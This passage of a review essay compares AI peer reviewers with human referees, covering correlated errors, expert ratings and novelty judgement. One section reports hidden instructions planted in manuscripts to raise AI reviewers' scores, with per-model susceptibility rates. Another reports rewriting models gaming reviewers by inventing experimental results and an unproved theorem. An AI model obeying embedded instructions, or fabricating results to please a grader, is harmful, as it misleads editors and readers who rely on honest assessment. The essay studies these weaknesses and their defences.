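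The fixed prompt probably accounts for much of this. Claude's most common stock phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in 22% of its simulated reviews. In a sample of AI-generated reviews from ICLR, where reviewers presumably wrote their own prompts, the most common phrase appeared in 0.8%. The simulated reviews were also about three times as long as the human ones. The small difference at ICLR is therefore a better guide to what happens when many people use chatbots separately, while the simulation is closer to what would happen if a conference ran one system on every paper.

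Neither result measures whether reviewers miss the same errors. As Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, two reviews can use similar language but criticise different things. One might object to the control group and the other to the sample size.

On the 60 papers, GPT's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14. The models' scores barely followed the human ones (0.15), so their agreement is little evidence that both recognised good papers. On 8,015 ICLR papers with reviews of both kinds, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Referees had submitted these AI reviews as official ones, so the area chairs could see both kinds of score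 when deciding which papers to accept. The chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would make the AI scores seem less informative than they were.

### Rewriting a paper to please its reviewer

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without doing any more science. They gave a model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, asked for a version that would score higher, and had AI reviewers read the result. They call this "paper laundering", and one automatic rewrite cost about 25 cents.

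They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), each on 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, significantly so in nearly every combination. The newer GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 with every reviewer, so better models help authors as well as reviewers.

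The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, possibly because GPT models had written the new versions. Goel and colleagues found a related bias when models graded one another's answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. An author might therefore get a higher score by writing with whichever model the conference uses for reviewing.

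The rewriting may also have made some papers better, because the rewriting model saw a list of each paper's weaknesses and may have explained some points more clearly. A human referee might have raised the score too. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting involved no new experiments and aimed at the reviewer's preferences, not at better science. Across all 60 papers, the rewriter added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than it removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust". The researchers also read five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly changes of style. The more substantial additions were largely invented, including a set of experimental results and a theorem without a proof.

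The invented results are the strongest evidence of gaming, because made-up experiments make a paper worse than the original, however well it is written. The word counts are weaker evidence, because adding "may" to an overconfident claim often improves it. No human experts rated the papers before and after the rewriting, so we don't know how much of the 0.45 points came from clearer writing. Baumann and colleagues include GPT-5.1's review of an earlier draft of the position paper in an appendix, and that review lists the lack of expert ratings among the draft's weaknesses.

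They add that even if rewriting made each paper clearer, it would do harm by making papers more alike. The rewritten abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals. (The paper reports 6,903 pairs for this comparison, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so the sample is unclear.) Similar abstracts do little harm if they are also easier to read. Incentives are the stronger worry. If every author used a rewriter, the papers' ranking might stay roughly the same, but an author who refused would fall behind.

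### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Some authors have tried hidden instructions, a cruder method than rewriting. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these work on 12 models. Each model reviewed 898 papers from three conferences, with and without one hidden instruction. The table gives the share of papers whose score rose with the instruction, among those the model had rated below 8 out of 10 without it.

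| Model | Release | NeurIPS 2022 papers (%) | ICLR 2023 papers (%) | ICLR 2025 papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
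| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 78.4 | 52.6 | 35.7 |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant to influence between 2024 and 2026, but Google's smaller models did not improve in the year to May 2026. The newest Google model was several times easier to influence than an Anthropic model released seven months earlier. Resistance therefore depends more on a model's developer than on its release date, and general gains in capability do not guarantee it.

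For the most resistant models, some of the remaining score increases are probably due to chance. Li and colleagues selected papers with lower scores, some of which would have scored higher on a second reading anyway, and they did not report a comparison test with a harmless insertion. Without that comparison, it is also hard to interpret their finding that GPT-5.4's reviews contained fewer negative remarks in about a third of cases, since that could easily happen between two ordinary runs.

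Li and colleagues used a single instruction to test all the models. When they varied its wording on Gemini 3 Flash, the effect changed greatly, so a model that resists one version might follow another. They did not test any defences, the larger Gemini models or any model released after May 2026.

### Choosing reviewers that differ

The usual remedy for shared mistakes is to combine models from different companies. Litvak's results support this up to a point, since another model caught most of the errors that one model missed. But knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it fails. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions. This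 rate, 3.3%, is about thirty times what correlations between pairs of models would predict, and it remained higher than predicted when the researchers kept only one model per company. An editor choosing a second reviewer would do better to test the candidates on papers with known errors and compare which errors they miss.

A weaker model may add as much to an AI reviewer as a second frontier model would, if it misses different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing frontier and open-weight judges added independent evidence. Suppose an editor has a frontier reviewer that finds 60% of errors, and the correlations between reviewers' misses match those in that study. Adding a second frontier reviewer that also finds 60%, with a correlation of 0.42, raises the share of errors found to 74%. Adding a weaker reviewer that finds only 40%, with a correlation of 0.07, also raises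 it to 74%. This calculation ignores false alarms, which the weaker reviewer would probably raise more often.

How the editor combines the reviews also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. An editor who kept only the criticisms that most AI reviewers made would likewise miss many errors that a single reviewer had caught, and might accept a false criticism because most reviewers made it. Checking every criticism is safer but takes more work.

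Varying the prompts is an easier way to get different reviews. AI reviews were much less alike at ICLR, where people used their own prompts and models, than in the simulation with one prompt, though the two sets of reviews also differ in other ways. Nobody seems to have measured whether varied prompts lead reviewers to miss different errors. A promising variation is to tell one reviewer to look only for omissions and another to compare the figures with the text, since models often don't check these unless prompted.

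### What better models can fix and what authors will adapt to

Stronger models may well stop obeying hidden instructions. A model only needs to treat the manuscript as material to assess rather than as instructions to follow, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that developers can largely achieve this. Developers also have a reason to fix this weakness, because it affects any model that reads web pages or email. Conferences can already screen for hidden instructions with a program that compares the text a reader sees on the page with the text the model receives, and rejects the file if they differ. ICLR also treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, which should deter authors who expect the screening to catch them.

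Screening does not work against rewriting, because the new text is visible and conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their prose. An author with access to the reviewer can also test several versions of a paper and submit the one that scores highest. Suppose that versions with the same scientific content get scores that vary around what the science deserves with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Submitting the best of ten versions then gains the author 0.77 points on average, and the rewriting costs $2.50.

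The author would gain less if the conference used a different reviewer. If that reviewer's preferences among the versions had a correlation of 0.4 with the first reviewer's, the author would keep only 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.31 points. A better model would also reduce the gain. If wording moved its scores by only 0.2 points, the author would gain 0.31 points even with access to the same model the conference used. Rewriting would gain nothing if the reviewer responded only to scientific merit, so this kind of gaming is partly a flaw that better models could fix.

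Better models cannot prevent all gaming, because a good reviewer should give credit for an additional experiment, and an author can invent one. The fabricated results in the rewritten papers might have looked the same if they had been real. Better judgement does not help unless the reviewer can also see the code, data or logs. Automated checks would also create new incentives, since authors will concentrate on whatever they know the reviewer rewards.

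Organisers can make the reviewer harder to predict by drawing the model and the prompt at random from a large set. This conflicts with another of Baumann and colleagues' recommendations, that conferences publish the prompts and model versions they use so that outsiders can check for bias. Publishing them after the decisions would satisfy both recommendations for one round, but authors could still practise on the old set before the next. Baumann and colleagues also recommend testing the system against rewritten papers before using it, which doesn't create this conflict. Organisers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because authors' rewriting tools will have improved too.

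## How AI reviews compare with expert reviews of real papers

Human referees miss errors too, so AI reviewers should be compared with them. In a 1998 trial by Godlee and colleagues, referees found only a quarter of the planted weaknesses. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 referees of the medical journal *BMJ*, run partly to see whether training helped. The referees read three clinical trial reports with deliberate errors, such as faulty randomisation. They found about 27% of the errors, which they did not know about beforehand, according to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report by GeekWeek on a retest with AI reviewers.

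Researchers led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California posted that retest as a preprint in October 2026. They gave the 2008 papers to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest model found more than half. Because the models might have memorised the old papers, the researchers added 58 trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in a Russian science magazine, reports that Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these trials. This result is important because there is otherwise little beyond anecdotal evidence about Opus 5.5.

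It is also far above the 71% that GPT-5.5 reached on Litvak's psychology papers, and the choice of errors may explain part of the difference. Гоменюк mentions ethics approval and biased allocation of patients among the points the models can flag. Checklists for clinical trials cover both, so a model is likely to look for them. Litvak's hardest errors were omissions that a reader had less reason to expect.

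The comparison with the referees is somewhat unfair. Nobody asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first flaw serious enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote *ReviewerGPT?*, made this point to *Science*, noting that an LLM does not stop looking. Some of the standards the models know were also introduced after the 2008 trial. The graders, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, come from the same company as the winner, although they had to follow a fixed answer key. Neither news report gives a false-positive rate, so we can't tell how many baseless complaints came with the 96%.

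An editor usually has more than one referee. Three referees who each found 27% of the errors independently would together find 61%. They would do better than the weakest of the 15 models, which found 53%, but Opus 5.5 would still do much better than the three referees.

Referees also disagree about which papers are good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. If the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, choosing papers at random would produce a figure of 75%, so the committees did only moderately better than chance.

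An AI reviewer that misses 40% of errors may therefore already be better than the referee an editor would otherwise use. This justifies a lower standard for missed errors, but not for invented references or duplicate reports, which referees presumably seldom produce.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has suggested comparing AI with the median referee, who is tired and unpaid. King and Worthington compared it with stronger reviewers. Their institute at Harvard runs rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. It tells the experts to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and help the author revise. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

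King and Worthington used all 134 reviews that rapidPeer had collected on 124 eligible papers between 2019 and 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers under two conditions. In the first, the model followed rapidPeer's guidelines and had no tools. In the second, it had a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better. They chose a judge from another company so that it would not be grading reviews by a related model.

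GPT-5.5 chose the AI review as better overall in all 134 pairs. It also rated the AI reviews higher on average in all seven areas: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory, framing, communication, and figures and tables. Three former editors of major journals compared ten randomly selected pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), according to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. King told Inside Higher Ed that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and so for rapidPeer, which would have served their own interests.

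The human evidence is only 30 judgements by editors on ten pairs of reviews. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval around the editors' 87% preference for AI reviews would be about 70% to 95%. But editors who read the same pair will tend to agree, so the effective sample size is between ten and 30. If it were ten, with the AI review preferred in nine, the interval would be roughly 60% to 98%. The editors almost certainly preferred the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to show whether that preference holds in every field.

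Erz (2026), who thinks highly of LLMs as reviewers, relays several other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The papers were almost all quantitative, although King and Worthington included some qualitative work. A language model drew up the list of areas for comparison, and nobody checked it against a list that people had made independently. The three editors may also have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. The second objection seems the most important to me, but only if the list favours what models do well. A long list probably does, because it favours a reviewer that comments on everything.

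### Whether the preferred review is the correct one

GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all 134 comparisons, but it may have done so because of the reviews' form. King and Worthington tested this by comparing only reviews of similar length and, separately, by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage both times. Musgrave complains in *The Machine Starts* that the study didn't test whether the AI reviews won on form or substance, which overlooks the rewriting. But rewriting changes only how a review sounds, so a human review that concentrates on two serious problems will still seem less thorough than one that comments on everything.

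A better objection, from Musgrave, is that the judges did not have the papers. King and Worthington say the overall ranking was based on the reviews alone. Without the paper, a judge can tell whether a criticism of the sampling is clear and specific, but not whether it is right.

King and Worthington therefore checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts as a separate step. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This is better evidence of quality than any of the preferences, but it covers only some mistakes. Checking the manuscript can show whether a reviewer is right that the sample size is missing, but not whether a reviewer is right to demand a larger sample than the field considers necessary.

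The study also measures only one of a referee's jobs, helping authors revise. The rapidPeer guidelines call for thorough help with revision, and the judges applied the same criteria. Musgrave thinks the best referees instead pick out the few points that should decide whether a paper is published. King and Worthington did not test whether AI reviews lead to better publication decisions, or even better revisions.

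Musgrave also had Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper. The model objected that they overstate their conclusions by generalising from a limited sample. By contrast, the models in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment barely reacted to overstatements of this kind, though a single review of a much-discussed paper is weak evidence.

### Scientists rate individual criticisms

In a May 2026 study, Kim and colleagues asked experts to rate each criticism separately. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The referee reports and a pre-review version of each manuscript were public, so the AI reviewers could read what the referees had read.

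The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the models couldn't find the published reviews. Each reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

The scientists rated each criticism on three criteria, in order:

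1. Correctness: does the problem exist, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
2. Significance, for correct criticisms only: would fixing the problem meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), improve it marginally (1) or not matter (0)?
3. Evidence, for criticisms with at least 1 point: does the reviewer give enough support?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it is correct, earns 2 points for significance and has enough evidence. The scientists also picked each paper's best and worst referee.

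| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | Fully positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated referee | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 significantly outperformed the top-rated referee in fully positive criticisms (*p* = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that referee. All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated referee, but their correct criticisms were more important than the referee's.

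Kim and colleagues consider the limit of five criticisms a stricter bar for AI, but it may have helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who can make only five criticisms will leave out typos. Referees had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms, and every typo they mentioned lowered their percentage. The scientists gave fully positive ratings to 544 criticisms from top-rated referees and 259 from GPT-5.2, so an author who wanted as many useful comments as possible would have learned more from the referee.

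The scientists' verdicts on whole reviews were also less favourable to AI. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated referee on 48.6% of papers, and the other two models did so on just under a third. The top-rated referee is a demanding standard, though, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the lowest-rated referee on 73.4% of papers.

GPT-5.2's advantage depends heavily on ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed on least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time.

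Public reviewing tools also differ in whether they make a few criticisms that are mostly good or many that are less reliable. prometheus-eval's *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page for a tool that Kim's team built, reports that 95.5% of the tool's criticisms were good, against 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. But the tool made only 4.7 criticisms per paper, while the other two made 11.1 and 18.6, so it produced about 4.5 good criticisms per paper, compared with about 7 from Stanford's tool and 11 from OpenAIReview. An automatic grader produced these figures, and the 95.5% may partly reflect its leniency, since the scientists rated only 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive.

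### Two verdicts on correctness

King and Worthington found that AI reviews contained far fewer incorrect claims than human reviews. But in Kim's study, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with 7.7% of the top-rated referee's.

Newer models may explain some of this difference, since Opus 4.8 is more recent than anything Kim and colleagues tested. The studies also used different human standards. King and Worthington compared the AI with every rapidPeer reviewer, not just the best one for each paper. In Kim's study, GPT-5.2 also compares well with the lowest-rated referees, who were wrong 20.9% of the time.

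The most important difference is probably what counted as a mistake. Kim's scientists knew the subfield's methods and could reject a criticism that described the paper accurately but was based on a misunderstanding of how such research works. Checking the criticism against the manuscript would not reveal that problem. Until experts rate Opus 4.8's reviews in the same way, King and Worthington's figure is good evidence that the model rarely misreads a paper, but weaker evidence that its advice is sound.

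### What AI reviewers add and what they repeat

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any referee's report on the same paper. The scientists considered 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the other criticisms, and rated 48% fully positive. So roughly one AI criticism in eight was both new and fully positive. At 4.2 criticisms per review, that is about one for every two AI reviews.

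An AI reviewer repeated 27% of an average referee's criticisms, about as many as a second referee did (26%). Replacing one of several referees with an AI reviewer would therefore only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms, but replacing all of them would reduce it much more. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the referees discussed, but made only 46% of the referees' criticisms.

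The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another much more than the human referees' did. Kim and colleagues count two criticisms as similar if both describe the same fault in the same part of the paper. By this definition, 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3% of pairs from two human referees.

That sevenfold difference overstates the problem, because the percentages depend on how many criticisms each review contains. Two referees with 8.8 criticisms each have about 77 possible pairs of criticisms, and 3% of those is between two and three matches, or about a quarter of each referee's list. Two AI reviewers with 4.2 criticisms each have about 18 possible pairs, and 21% of those is nearly four matches, or most of each list. On this rough calculation, the proportion of each review that overlaps is about three times as high for AI reviewers as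 for referees. The limit of five probably adds to the overlap by steering every model towards the most obvious major faults.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of similarity between AI reviews than Baumann and colleagues' comparison of wording, because it concerns the criticisms themselves. If an editor asks a second AI reviewer for its five main points, the first will probably have made most of them already.

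### Which weaknesses would last

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers that the referees did not share. Three of them account for most of the incorrect criticisms, and each of the three has a different likely remedy.

The AI reviewers lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files. The papers had 5.5 supplementary files on average, and one came with 8,285 files of code, which a human referee wouldn't read either. Stronger models and better tools should both help. For example, a scaffold could make the model search every file for a control before reporting it missing.

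They also had a limited grasp of the methods that particular subfields accept. For example, a reviewer might object that an experiment has only three replicates, in a field where each one takes months and three is normal. A stronger model may have learned the convention, and a search tool could find other papers with three replicates. Neither will help much if labs follow the convention without writing it down. This weakness will probably shrink but not disappear, and last longest in small fields that publish little.

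Finally, the AI reviewers were too critical of minor issues. Greater intelligence or a search tool would not necessarily fix this, because a model may exaggerate an issue it can tell is minor. Developers could train the habit away by penalising exaggerated complaints. Kim's instructions may also have encouraged it by letting the model list five problems, since it might overstate a minor one to reach five.

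All three models now have successors. To test later models without recruiting more experts, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that applies the scientists' criteria automatically. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an F1 of 50.5% on it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and GPT-5.4 41.4%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show which of the 16 weaknesses remain.

### Why the medical comparisons disagree

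Two other studies from 2026, both summarised by King and Worthington, each compared AI and human reviews of the same medical manuscripts, and they reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews AI had written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

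The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. A ChatGPT review might make six clear, polite and well-organised points where the referees make ten between them. It would rate lower on substance and variety, but an editor could still approve of it. The *BMJ Open* study also tested only one company's product. Differences in model version and prompt could matter just as much, but King and Worthington's summary does not specify either.

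A third comparison, from the group that publishes the *BMJ*, suggests that a reviewer doesn't have to be very capable to get high ratings from editors. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all old by late 2026) review manuscripts with one fixed prompt. An experienced editor scored the AI and referee reviews on an established questionnaire with eight items, each worth up to five points. The AI reviews averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.7 for the referees, and 4.0 for constructiveness, against 3.0.

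These are preliminary results from one editor and five manuscripts, and the full study will cover 200. But if they hold up, they give less reason to take a high rating as a sign that a reviewer finds errors. Models of GPT-4o and o3's generation could already write reviews that an editor preferred, but GPT-4o accepted nearly every paper in Verma's test, and o3 found only a fifth of the errors in SPOT.

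### Judging novelty and importance

These comparisons provide little evidence about whether AI reviewers can recognise a new or important paper. King and Worthington's seven areas include theory and framing, but not novelty or importance. Kim's scientists rated the significance of each criticism rather than of the paper. A reviewer could make significant criticisms of a paper's statistics without noticing that its main idea was new.

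King and Worthington cite 2025 work by Shin and colleagues as evidence that AI reviewers fail to recognise or reward novelty. That work concerns older models, and literature search may have helped since then. The AAAI-26 system had search, yet weak judgement of novelty and significance was still the most common complaint about it. Nobody measured how the system would have judged novelty without search, so the complaints don't show whether search helped. King and Worthington's second condition added both search and a new prompt, so its results can't separate their effects. A proper test would run one model with and without search on papers whose closest predecessors experts had already identified.

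Developers have begun to score originality on a large scale. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes QED, a system from a company founded by the molecular biologist Oded Rechavi. It scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity, without seeing the authors' names or institutions, and listed the top 1%. Among nearly 3,000 scored preprints that journals had published, higher scores tended to go with higher-ranking journals, though there were clear mismatches in both directions. The company reports that experts found the scores a reasonable estimate of quality, but this comes from its own white paper.

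Researchers have objected to the idea as well as the method. A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Spichak (2026) that the score is too reductive for much of what scientists care about. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich, thinks the score could be an interesting alternative to judging papers by their journal, but says nobody should use it to evaluate careers.

Agreement with the decisions of journals or conferences is a weak test of an AI reviewer's scores. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and two committees each reject half of the papers the other accepts, as at NeurIPS, then both accept 12.5% of submissions, each accepts another 12.5% that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 62.5%, so they agree on 75%. An AI reviewer that predicted 75% of the first committee's decisions would be as accurate as the second committee, but a program that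 rejected every paper would also be right 75% of the time.

Rankings avoid that problem, and in Baumann and colleagues' data, AI scores separated accepted from rejected ICLR papers less well than human scores did. But an AI reviewer would score worse on this measure if it recognised good papers that the committee had wrongly rejected.

Citations do not depend on a committee, but they have other faults. A sound paper in a small field may get fewer citations than a mediocre one in a fashionable field, and researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Citations also take years to accumulate. The preprints that Rechavi's company scored date from May 2025 to April 2026, so their citation counts are not yet very informative. If a current model is tested on older papers, it may have learned from its training data which of them became famous, and could appear to predict their influence when it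 is only reproducing what it learned.

An AI reviewer's scores could predict citations well on average and still fail on the papers where judgement matters most. King and Worthington warn that AI tends towards conventional and majority views, and that AI reviews could push science in the same direction. Unconventional papers that turn out to be important are rare, so a reviewer could undervalue nearly all of them and its scores would still correlate strongly with citations. To test for this, researchers would need to have AI reviewers score papers too recent for their outcomes to be in the models' training data, wait to see which unconventional ones become important, and analyse the scores for those papers separately.
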